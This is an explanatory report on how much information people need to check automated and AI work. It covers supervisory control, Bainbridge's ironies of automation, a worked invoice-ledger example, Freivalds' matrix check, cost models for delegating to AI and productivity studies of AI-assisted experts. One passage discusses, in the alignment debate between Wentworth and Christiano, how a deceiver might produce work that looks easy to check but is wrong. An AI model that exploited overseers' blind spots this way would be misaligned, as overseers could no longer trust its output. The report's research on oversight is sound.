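# How much information people need to check automated work

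## What does it mean to check automated work?

Automated work is work that a machine does in place of a person. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course, a control computer runs a chemical plant, a robot fills prescriptions in a pharmacy, and an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out a task of many steps with little human help) writes software. In most of these settings, a person called the overseer still has to judge whether the machine did the job correctly and decide whether to accept the work, correct it or reject it. Engineers and psychologists have studied overseers since at least the 1960s, at first in control rooms and cockpits and lately in offices. Much of their research concerns how much information an overseer needs to make that decision.

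### From doing the job to supervising it

The standard account of how the person's job changes is supervisory control, an idea that the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan developed from the 1960s on. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984) describes a control loop in which a computer reads its sensors, acts on the process, then reads the sensors again and corrects itself, with no person involved in the individual steps. The human sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives reports. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, who turn a manager's general directions into detailed actions and then summarize the details for the manager. Even an elevator operator who presses the "door open" button for a late passenger is exercising supervisory control over the automatic door.

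Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into five functions: planning what the computer should do, instructing it, monitoring how it carries out the instructions, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience so as to plan better. These functions feed into one another at different speeds. The supervisor makes small adjustments continually while monitoring, takes longer to give new instructions after an intervention, and takes longest to apply lessons to the next plan.

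The supervisor's work is therefore intermittent and mostly mental, whereas the operator's was continuous and manual. Less obviously, the supervisor also sees the process only through the computer whose work is in question. Sheridan and Hennessy accept that nobody in this position can follow every event, or weigh every relevant factor even with full access to the data. Their ideal system gives the supervisor all the information that suits a particular decision and no more. It is hard to disagree with that goal, but it doesn't include a method for finding out how much information a given decision needs.

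### Bainbridge's puzzle

Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation* that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, yet then asks the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well. The paper is mainly about process industries, with some examples from the flight deck.

Bainbridge sees two difficulties in checking automated work. The first is that an operator can only recognise a fault by knowing what correct behaviour looks like, which is hard in some processes. In batch production, for example, temperatures and pressures have to follow a particular path over time, so the operator needs special training or a special display to know what they should be at any moment. The second, more fundamental difficulty is that if engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more factors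 and more exact criteria. No person can then check in real time that the computer is following its rules, so the operator can only judge in general terms whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is also unclear whose view should win when the two disagree, and Bainbridge calls the operator's job "an impossible task".

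The obvious remedies tend to bring the problem back. A display could show the target values next to the actual ones, but a computer that can calculate the targets can also make the comparison, and then somebody has to check the computer. Some plants made operators write down readings by hand to keep their attention on a steady process, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Engineers could also have the computer make decisions using methods and at a pace that a person can follow. That would help, though it may mean giving up the most efficient method, which was the reason for automating.

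Bainbridge's argument is strong for a process that is still running, but it depends on the checker having to keep up with the machine and having to make the decision over again in order to judge it. Neither has to be true once the machine has finished. An overseer can spend an hour on a result that took the machine a second, and there may be ways to test it without repeating the job. This fits Bainbridge's conclusion that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it. The problem that remains for finished work is mostly the time that checking takes, since a company gains nothing if a machine saves a day of work and its output takes a day to check.

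Recent writers find the same puzzle outside the control room. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes office workers whose job is shifting from producing content to evaluating and verifying what generative AI produces. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that guidelines and on-screen messages urge users to "audit" and "double-check" AI output, but users have almost no tools for doing so effectively.

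### Watching, checking and setting the task

People use "checking" for at least three activities: watching work in progress, examining a finished result, and asking whether someone gave the machine the right task.

Sheridan's "monitoring" covered both watching and examining, which suits a plant that runs continuously better than a job with a finished product. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working with AI coding agents and had each draw a diagram of how they supervise. The developers treated review of the completed work as a separate stage from monitoring. They also described a stage that Sheridan's scheme lacks, waiting, in which the developer leaves the agent running and turns to another task or, as one admitted, watches YouTube. Oversight then depends almost entirely on the review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026),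 in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and similarly distinguished real-time monitoring from review after the fact. They also identified two earlier kinds of oversight, setting limits on the agent before giving it a task and working out the plan with it.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether work meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether those were the right requirements. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with expressing the difference in 1984 as two questions, "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?" NASA warns in its systems engineering handbook that a system can pass verification and then fail validation, for instance because the engineers never learned how its users would work with it.

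In practice the distinction is less clear, because someone verifying a result may well discover a fault in the instructions. One developer told Park and colleagues that a plan never captures everything the developer wants, and that the gaps only show up at review.

From here on, this report mainly discusses checking finished results. Mitchell and colleagues, however, argue that people have to assess AI agents' work while it runs, because agents can take actions that are hard or impossible to undo and reviewing outputs does not reliably catch the errors. The point about irreversible actions seems right. Checking a finished result protects people only if it happens before the consequences, such as before a payment leaves the bank or new code goes live.

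### Two hundred invoices

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A company receives 200 invoices from its suppliers in one month. Software reads each invoice and enters it in the ledger, the company's record of what it has spent and what it owes. Each entry includes the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and an account code, which marks the kind of spending, such as travel or repairs. A clerk has to approve the entries before the company pays anyone.

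The clerk needs a specification, which is a statement of what counts as doing the work correctly. Here it might say that the ledger contains exactly one entry for every invoice received, and that each entry shows the supplier and amount from the invoice and the account code that the company's rules prescribe. Few jobs have a specification this firm. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Sheridan devised supervisory control for systems with clear ground truth, meaning settled facts to compare the machine's work against. Mitchell and colleagues point out that long texts and computer code often have no single correct answer. Invoices are relatively easy to check, except for the account code, because two competent accountants can disagree about whether a new engine for an old van is a repair or an investment.

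Validation is a separate matter even in bookkeeping. Software may correctly enter an invoice for goods that never arrived. It did what the company asked, but the company forgot to ask for a comparison with the delivery records.

To judge an entry, the clerk needs evidence, meaning information that would look different if the software had done the work wrongly. If the software puts a green tick beside every entry it saves, the tick is not evidence that the amount is right, because it would also appear beside a wrong amount. An image of the original invoice is evidence, as long as the clerk can read it.

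Verification cost is the time and effort an overseer spends to reach a judgement on one piece of work. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, measured the time in an experiment where an automated aid diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. It was the number of seconds from the alarm until the participant confirmed or vetoed the aid's diagnosis. In the ledger example, the clerk has to spend this time and effort 200 times, unless it is safe to check only a sample.

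The clerk can make two kinds of error. Accepting a bad entry means that the company pays the wrong sum or the wrong firm. Rejecting a good entry means that somebody retypes it needlessly, perhaps adding a mistake, while the supplier waits for the money. A clerk could avoid the first error completely by rejecting every entry, or the second by approving every entry, but either way the clerk wouldn't have checked anything. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual, rejecting all of the controller's work whether or not it was good.

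Psychologists have paid more attention to accepting bad work, and they have two terms for it. A commission error is acting on an automated result that is wrong, as when the clerk approves an incorrect amount and the company pays it. Automation bias is the tendency, which experiments can measure, to accept an automated result instead of searching for information oneself. Automation bias can lead to commission errors, which Reichenbach and colleagues divide into three kinds. The overseer may skip some of the information that would have exposed the mistake, look at all of it without taking it in, or notice the contradiction and follow the machine anyway. A better screen might keep overseers from skipping information, but it is less clear how it could help a clerk who saw the discrepancy and still trusted the software.

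### What the clerk would have to see

Necessary information is the smallest set of facts that establishes whether a given result is right. In the spacecraft experiment, tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them. The researchers had worked out which readings a complete check of each diagnosis required, so they could record what share of those readings the participant opened. A single reading was often not enough, because similar faults differed in the relation between readings. Similarly, the clerk can't tell whether a ledger entry of £1,450 is correct without also seeing the £1,540 on the invoice.

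What is necessary depends on what might be wrong.

| Error | Example | What the clerk has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The invoice is for £1,540 and the entry is for £1,450 | The amount in the entry and the total on the invoice |
| Supplier | The entry names Harlow Print, but the invoice came from Harlow Printing Services | The supplier record behind the entry, and the name and tax number on the invoice |
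| Account code | The entry files a laptop repair under new equipment | The code, the description of the purchase and the company's coding rules |
| Duplicate | A supplier sent one invoice by post and again by email, and the software entered both | Other entries from the same supplier, including those of earlier months |
| Missing invoice | The software skipped an invoice with a poor scan | A record of the invoices received that does not come from the ledger |

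The clerk can find a wrong amount or supplier by comparing one entry with one invoice. To check the account code, the clerk also needs the coding rules and sometimes needs to know what the purchase was for, which may not be in any document. Checking entries one at a time won't reveal a duplicate, because each copy matches the invoice it came from. It also won't reveal an invoice missing from the ledger, because there is no entry to check.

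If a screen showed every ledger entry next to an image of its invoice, a clerk could study all 200 pairs carefully, approve them all, and still miss both a duplicate entry and an invoice that was never entered. Counting the entries would not necessarily reveal these errors, because if the software entered one invoice twice and skipped another, the ledger would still hold exactly 200 entries.

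## Is checking always easier than doing?

People often assume that checking work takes less effort than doing it, and sometimes it takes far less. Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply together to give it. Someone factoring 8,633 by hand can try dividing it by each prime in turn, and will succeed at the 24th, which is 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes only one multiplication. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a post on a mathematics blog, describes the same gap for the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can confirm the factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difficulty.

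Nobody has proved that factoring has to be hard, though, so the gap may shrink if someone finds a better method. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies have told the US government about discoveries that affect the security of some current encryption. According to *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026), no company has publicly announced a way to crack RSA encryption, which relies on factoring.

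Sudoku is a more familiar case. Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that solving a puzzle can be painstaking, while checking a completed one takes seconds. The checker has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. The checker also needs to see the original puzzle, because a grid can pass all 27 checks and still be the solution to a different puzzle.

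### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Factoring and sudoku involve searching for an answer, but checking can also take less work than doing when the job is a routine calculation, such as multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). To multiply matrices A and B, a computer combines each row of A with each column of B. If both have n rows and n columns, the product has n² entries, and the ordinary method uses n multiplications for each entry, or n³ in total. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check whether a matrix C is the product of A and B without working out the product again.

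The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, and multiplies A by the result. The checker then multiplies C by r and compares the two lists. If they differ, C is certainly wrong.

Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, give a pair of small matrices that suits a worked example. A has the rows (2, 3) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (1, −6) and (1, 6). Their product has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). Suppose that a memory fault swaps the columns, so that the computer reports (6, 5) and (6, 7). If the checker happens to pick r = (1, 0), multiplying B by r gives (1, 1), and multiplying A by that gives (5, 7). The reported matrix gives (6, 6), so it must be wrong. There are only four possible choices of r:

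| r | A times (B times r) | Reported C times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | The error passes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (6, 6) | The test exposes the error |
| (0, 1) | (6, 6) | (5, 7) | The test exposes the error |
| (1, 1) | (11, 13) | (11, 13) | The error passes |

One round therefore has an even chance of catching this error. Ji and colleagues use the example to show the weakness of an older method that compares row and column totals. Swapping the columns leaves every total unchanged, so repeating that method never reveals the error. Counting ledger entries fails for much the same reason when the software has entered one invoice twice and skipped another. Freivalds' test avoids this problem because the checker picks r at random after the computer has produced its answer, and no wrong answer passes for every r.

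The University of Washington's *lecture 13* proves that no wrong answer can pass for more than half of the possible choices of r. Suppose C is wrong in row i and column j, and fix every number in r except the j-th. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the i-th difference between the checker's two lists by the size of the error. The difference can't be zero both before and after the change, so at least one of the two choices exposes the error.

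If the checker repeats the test k times with fresh random lists, the chance that a wrong product passes every time is at most 1 in 2^k. After 20 rounds, that chance is less than one in a million. Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about 3n² ordinary multiplications. For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, while the full product takes a billion. For the 2 by 2 example, a single round takes 12 multiplications, while redoing the product takes only eight. Twenty rounds save work only when the matrices have more than 60 rows.

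The comparison with n³ somewhat overstates the gap, because there are faster ways to multiply. Volker Strassen found one in 1969 that takes about n^2.81 operations, and many researchers came to expect that the exponent could eventually fall to 2. Checking a very large product would then have taken hardly fewer operations than calculating it. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the exponent cannot fall below 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. Matrix multiplication is thus provably harder to do than to check, as long as the checker can accept a tiny chance of error. The guaranteed advantage grows slowly, though, and when n is 10,000, n^(9/4) is only ten times n².

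### Problems with short certificates

Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, extra information that lets a computer confirm the answer quickly. For example, "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP if sudokus can be any size, and the certificate is a completed grid. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube.

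A certificate can be separate from the solution. Proving that a large number is prime can take a computer a long time, but *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* points out that a program can produce a certificate along with its answer, and another computer can check that certificate quickly.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, rather than just check. Whether P and NP are the same has been an open question for 55 years. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists think they are different. If so, some problems are far harder to solve than to check. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic version of the conjecture that P and NP are different. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had considered that version a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s.

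Every problem in NP is easy to check by definition, so a proof that P and NP differ would show only that some easily checked problems are hard to solve. This would be of limited help to an overseer, because most jobs that people hand to machines come with no guarantee that they are easy to check.

### Easy, equal and reversed cases

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gives examples from outside mathematics in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Similarly, answers that take hundreds of web pages to find are often easier to check, because a checker can search directly for whether a proposed answer fits. The Instagram example is a bit too optimistic, because a visitor can't see whether the site stores passwords safely.

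In other cases, checking takes about as long as doing. Wei's examples are adding two 900-digit numbers and following someone else's data-processing code to make sure it works. Reading the digits takes about as long as adding them, so even a clever way of checking the sum would save little time.

Checking can also take much longer than doing. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

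Wei lists five conditions that make checking easy:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- The outcome of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

Wei is mainly interested in training AI, and the "verifier's law" of the title is that the more a task meets these conditions, the easier it is to train AI to do it. An overseer who only has to accept or reject something does not need the ranking. In the ledger, invoice amounts meet the other four conditions fairly well. Account codes fail the first because competent accountants disagree about them, and faster checking will not resolve that disagreement.

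Wei observes that preparation can make checking easier relative to doing, which is the most useful point in the essay for anyone designing a check. Marking a competition mathematics problem is trivial with an answer key, and a programmer with a good set of tests can check code quickly without reading it. In other cases, preparation may help only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers makes it easier to check whether somebody has named one, but the list won't include them all.

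Preparation also takes work. Somebody has to solve the problem to write the answer key, so the key saves effort only if it is used to check many answers. Tests cover only the mistakes their writer thought of.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) uses advance preparation to make checking faster than doing. Its system lets a person run a large language model on somebody else's server and check the server's arithmetic, most of which consists of multiplying a fixed matrix by a changing list of numbers. Freivalds' test doesn't help here, because its first step takes as much work as the multiplication. Checking a few randomly chosen numbers in the answer would be quick, but it would usually miss a single wrong one. The system therefore encodes the matrix in advance, in a way that spreads any error in the answer over many of the values that the user's computer might check. For a matrix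 with 16,384 rows, the user's computer then needed 7.27 milliseconds, including the time to hide the user's data from the server, compared with 135.12 milliseconds to do the multiplication itself. The encoding takes a lot of computation, but it is worthwhile because the same matrix is used for every request.

### The program that halts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that checking is not generally easier than doing, and that people believe otherwise because they think of problems in NP, whose solutions can be checked quickly. His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop instead of running forever. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print a word and stop. But no single method can correctly determine whether every program halts. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then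 does the opposite of what the method predicts, so the method would be wrong about that program.

The mathematics is right, but the example compares two different jobs. The writer can choose any program that halts and will naturally choose a simple one, while the checker has to judge whatever program arrives. One commenter on Wentworth's post illustrates this with a pile of sand that has to be more than six inches tall. A builder can make it twelve inches to be safe. A checker who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need very precise instruments to judge it, but could ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asked for a program that halts can send back any program too complicated to judge.

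Another commenter notes that checking an answer never has to be harder than producing it, because the checker can solve the problem independently and compare the results. That is true when there is only one right answer, but writing a second essay does not show that the first is accurate. A company that checks this way also saves nothing by automating.

A better response is to refuse anything that is hard to check. Many websites, for example, don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because it is hard to tell whether it is harmless. Visitors have to use a simpler format that is easier to check.

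The drawback of rejecting work that can't be checked depends on how much of that work is good. Suppose the clerk can't read the scans for 20 of the 200 invoices, but the software still entered 18 of them correctly. If the clerk rejects all 20 entries, that prevents two wrong payments, but somebody has to ask for 20 new copies, 18 of them for entries that were already correct. That is probably worth the trouble. If 150 of the scans were unreadable, the company would be close to doing the whole job by hand again.

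Sometimes the part that is hard to check is also what makes the work useful. A checker could ensure that programs halt by accepting only those that never repeat a step, but almost every useful program repeats something. Bainbridge suggests that a control computer should use methods an operator can follow, but this may similarly make it less efficient.

Refusal also does not help with work that looks easy to check but is wrong. Wentworth points out that someone who wants to deceive a checker will look for such cases. The commenter with the pile of sand answers that a third party can point out the flaw, and that confirming a flaw is usually much easier than finding it. For example, a critic who says that a program has a security hole can prove it by breaking in. Wentworth evidently was not persuaded, since *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, his later post, traces his differences with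 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy.

The answer about critics is convincing for individual flaws, but much less so when an overseer has to conclude that no flaws are left, as another commenter objects. A critic may stop finding problems because the program is sound or because the critic has missed something. How much this matters depends on the standard the overseer has to meet. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake.

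### "The cheapest" and "all of them"

Claims such as "this program has no flaws", "this is the cheapest" and "these are all of them" are about every item in a collection. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but confirming it may mean going through the whole collection again.

Suppose an AI agent searches online shops and reports that the cheapest fridge of a certain size costs £312. The buyer can easily check that the fridge exists, is the right size and costs £312. If a friend finds one for £290, the agent was wrong. But if nobody finds a cheaper one, there could still be one in a shop the agent never visited, and the buyer can only find out by repeating the search. A claim that this is the best fridge for the buyer would be even harder to check, because few people could specify exactly what would make a fridge the best for them, and a faster search wouldn't help them do that.

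A completed sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, but not that it has only one. Checking that a puzzle has only one solution, or none, is harder. As *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* puts it, "how do you know whether you've looked hard enough?"

A certificate can sometimes replace the search. Imagine a workshop that earns £30 on each table and £20 on each chair. It has time to make four items a day and enough wood for two tables. Planning software recommends two tables and two chairs, which earn £100. The owner can tell that this is the best plan without trying every other combination. Four items at £20 each would earn £80, and each table adds £10. There is only enough wood for two tables, so no plan can earn more than £100. Software for some kinds of optimization problem can produce a certificate like this automatically, so a phone can verify a plan that took a powerful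 computer to find. There is no similar certificate for the fridge, because the prices in the shops the agent visited don't limit what another shop might charge.

The missing invoice is more like the fridge than the workshop. One forgotten invoice in somebody's inbox would prove the ledger incomplete, but to confirm that nothing is missing, the clerk has to check the places where invoices arrive, such as the post and the company's email accounts, and look for each invoice in the ledger. This repeats the software's work of collecting the invoices, although the clerk doesn't have to retype the amounts or choose the account codes again.

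The company could make the check much easier by preparing for it. If the mailroom stamps every invoice with the next number as it arrives, and the ledger records that number, the clerk only has to look for numbers that are missing or appear twice. If the software skips invoice 137 and enters invoice 52 twice, the clerk can find both mistakes this way. But the clerk would miss a duplicate if a supplier sent the same invoice once by post and once by email, because each copy would get its own number. To catch that, the clerk would have to compare the suppliers' own invoice numbers.

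It also matters who stamps the invoices. If the software numbers them itself, an invoice it overlooks gets no number and leaves no gap in the sequence. Having the mailroom stamp them avoids that problem, but only for invoices that reach the mailroom. If a supplier sends an invoice to an employee who has left, the company may not find out until the supplier asks about the missing payment.

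## How long does checking take compared with doing the work?

Handing a task to a machine saves a person time only if giving the instructions, checking the result and correcting it take less time than doing the task by hand. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, express this as a formula for a worker who can either do a task or delegate it to AI. Doing the task costs C_w. Delegating it costs, on average:

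C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w

- C_a is the cost of having the AI do the task. Huang and colleagues often set it to zero, but it could include the time spent writing instructions.
- s is the effort the worker puts into checking, from 0 for none to 1 for the most possible.
- C_v(s) is the cost of a check with that much effort.
- p_a is the probability that the AI gets the task right, so 1 − p_a is the probability that it gets it wrong.
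- φ(s) (the Greek letter phi) is the probability that the check reveals an error if there is one.

The last term accounts for corrections, because the worker redoes the task whenever the check reveals an AI error.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and giving the AI its instructions takes two minutes. The AI gets the task right 80% of the time, and a 15-minute check reveals 90% of its errors. Out of 100 tasks, the AI gets 20 wrong, and the worker finds and redoes 18 of them. Redoing those adds an average of 10.8 minutes per task, so the total is 2 + 15 + 10.8 = 27.8 minutes per task. That is less than half the time the work takes by hand, but two of the 100 results are still wrong.

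Now suppose the worker wants to find every error, and finding them all takes 45 minutes per task. The total rises to 2 + 45 + 12 = 59 minutes, which saves one minute. Over 100 tasks, the worker spends an extra 52 hours to remove the last two errors, or 26 hours for each. That would be far too long for typing errors in a memo, but it could be well worth it for errors in drug doses.

Huang and colleagues assume that checking generally has diminishing returns. The worker finds the obvious mistakes in the first few minutes, but may have to repeat a calculation or consult an expert to find the rest.

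By the same formula, a complete check saves time only if it takes less than p_a × C_w − C_a, which is 46 minutes in the example. If the AI were right only half the time, the limit would be 28 minutes. A longer check can therefore still save time when the AI is more reliable, although people may feel less need for one.

The formula doesn't include the time lost when a worker rejects a correct result. If the worker in the example rejected a tenth of the correct results, redoing them would add 4.8 minutes per task. The formula also assumes that the worker starts over after finding an error. Huang and colleagues extend it to let the worker repair the result in a fraction of the time. If repairs took half as long as redoing the task, the total time with the complete check would be 53 minutes instead of 59.

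### What suits the worker and what suits the employer

The worker spends the time checking, but the employer usually bears most of the damage when an error gets through. Suppose that for each error in the example, the worker loses the equivalent of one hour, perhaps in apologies, and the company loses the equivalent of ten. For simplicity, assume also that the company bears the full cost of the worker's time and that the worker never makes mistakes when working by hand.

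| What the worker does | Working time per task | Wrong results | Total cost to the worker | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 60 minutes | 0% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Delegates without checking | 2 minutes | 20% | 14 minutes | 122 minutes |
| Delegates with a 15-minute check | 27.8 minutes | 2% | 29 minutes | 39.8 minutes |
| Delegates with a complete check | 59 minutes | 0% | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |

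The worker does best by delegating without checking, but this is the worst option for the company and costs it about twice as much as having no AI. The company would prefer the 15-minute check.

Huang and colleagues prove that this kind of conflict can arise when the employer has more at stake in the result than the worker. In their basic model, the worker's best choice is always to do the task by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check. A small change in the worker's skill or the AI's can abruptly change which choice is best. A better AI can therefore leave the employer worse off if it leads a worker who is bad at spotting errors to stop working by hand. Workers who are good at spotting errors become more valuable, even if they are slow at the task.

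These are theorems about rational workers, and Huang and colleagues did not test them in real workplaces. Still, the conflict can arise even when nobody trusts the AI too much, so warning people about the AI's mistakes may not remove it. Huang and colleagues suggest that employers reward workers for checking if they can observe it. But an employer can more easily observe how long somebody spends on a check than how carefully they do it.

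### Reviewing professional work

The most direct comparison comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks based on the real work of experienced professionals. For 220 tasks from 44 occupations, *GDPval* estimates that an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do the task and 109 minutes, or 27% as long, to review an AI model's attempt.

They then calculated how much time an expert would save by trying the AI first. The calculation has the same form as the formula above and assumes that the check finds every failure. The expert reviews the AI's work and does the whole task by hand unless the work is better than a human expert's. In another version, the expert keeps asking the AI for new attempts and reviews each one.

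| AI model | Share of its work that beat the human expert's | Speed-up without any review | Speed-up with one attempt | Speed-up with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

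A number below 1 means that using the AI takes longer than working without it. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, but an expert who tried it once, reviewed the output, and redid the task if necessary would save only about 44 of the 404 minutes. With GPT-4o, experts would lose time because they would spend 109 minutes on each review and then usually have to do the task themselves.

At these speeds, an AI has to succeed at least 27% of the time to save any time. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones fail less often. But even if every attempt succeeded, an expert who spent 109 minutes reviewing each one would complete at most 3.7 times as many tasks as by hand, and only faster reviewing could raise that limit.

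Software logged the review times, but the experts reported their own completion times, which other professionals then validated. Elsewhere in the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues give an average completion time of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would lower the ratio to 19%. The reviewers also ranked two or more versions and wrote detailed justifications, which probably took longer than simply accepting or rejecting one piece of work. On the other hand, they could compare the AI's work with a finished version by a human expert, which an overseer would not normally have.

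The standard for success was also strict. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they most often rated it acceptable but weaker. Only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". An overseer who accepted adequate work would redo fewer tasks and save more time than the table shows. The calculation also leaves out the time companies spend reviewing human work. If a manager would have read the document anyway, only the extra reading time should count against using AI.

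*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) later timed experts who used AI throughout the same 220 tasks, including the time they spent writing instructions, waiting, reviewing and correcting. They took about 23% less time than experts without AI, on an average that gives more weight to occupations with a larger share of the economy.

The assisted experts' work also seems to have been better. The AI model GLM 5.2 matched or beat it only about half as often as it did the work of unaided experts, so the assisted experts may have spent some of the time they saved on improving quality. However, an AI judge made these comparisons, and it agreed with human experts in only 23 of 32 cases. When GLM 5.2 did match or beat the assisted experts, it took 84% less time than they did. That figure leaves out the time someone would need to find out which tasks the AI had done well, so it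 doesn't measure the time saved by removing the human.

### Checking code

Researchers have timed the use of AI most closely among programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For most of the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had shortened their work by 20%.

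Becker and colleagues also labelled what the developers were doing in screen recordings. In 44 tasks with AI, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task. They also wrote code themselves, which may help explain why this share is small even though 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code. The 9% doesn't cover all the checking, because the researchers recorded testing and debugging separately. It is also a share of everything the developers did, so it isn't the ratio of checking time to doing time.

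Reviewing alone doesn't explain why AI slowed the developers down. If the 44 recordings are typical, the tasks with AI would have taken about 8% longer even if reviewing had taken no time. The developers also had to write instructions and wait for answers, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes and solving it by hand.

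*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the same data and finds a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how one summarizes the times. With a method suited to so few developers, the uncertainty range just includes no slowdown. With AI, developers also spent 5.2 minutes longer per task fixing their code after a colleague had reviewed it, with a range from 0.6 minutes less to 12.1 minutes more. If this increase is real, some errors got past the developers' own checks and took time to fix later.

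METR (2026) ran a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, but both estimates are compatible with no saving. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. Some participants also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the AI was running. In the cost formula, time spent waiting for the AI belongs in C_a only if the developer can't use it for other work.

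AI can also create checking work for people who did not ask for its help. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that writes patches, or small code changes, to address a reviewer's comments on a colleague's code. In a randomized trial, reviewers who saw these patches spent 5.5% longer looking at the code, because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. The tool's developers then collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen but left them visible to the colleague who wrote the code. In a second trial, reviews took no longer than usual.

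### Reading X-rays with AI

In medicine, checking can take longer than doing the original job. Huang and colleagues analysed 38 X-ray cases that one clinician read both with and without AI, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The clinician took longer with the AI, which supplied probabilities for 14 medical conditions. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts' labels for all 14. The clinician was right in 17 cases alone and 15 with AI, while the AI alone was right in 14.

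Huang and colleagues nevertheless estimated that a reading with AI takes about two-thirds as long as one without, after subtracting time for using the screen and entering the findings. For each case where the clinician left the AI's answer unchanged, the researchers subtracted as much time as a whole reading without AI takes. That seems far too much, especially since the clinician also had to enter findings when working alone.

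The unadjusted times make more sense. A clinician who wants to know whether the AI is right about an X-ray has to look at the X-ray, which is most of the job, and reading the AI's 14 probabilities adds to the work. One clinician and 38 cases are too few to show how common this is, and a difference of two correct readings may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues excluded cases in which the clinician seemed to overrule a correct AI answer, which probably makes the readings with AI look better than they were.

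### Why the ratios differ

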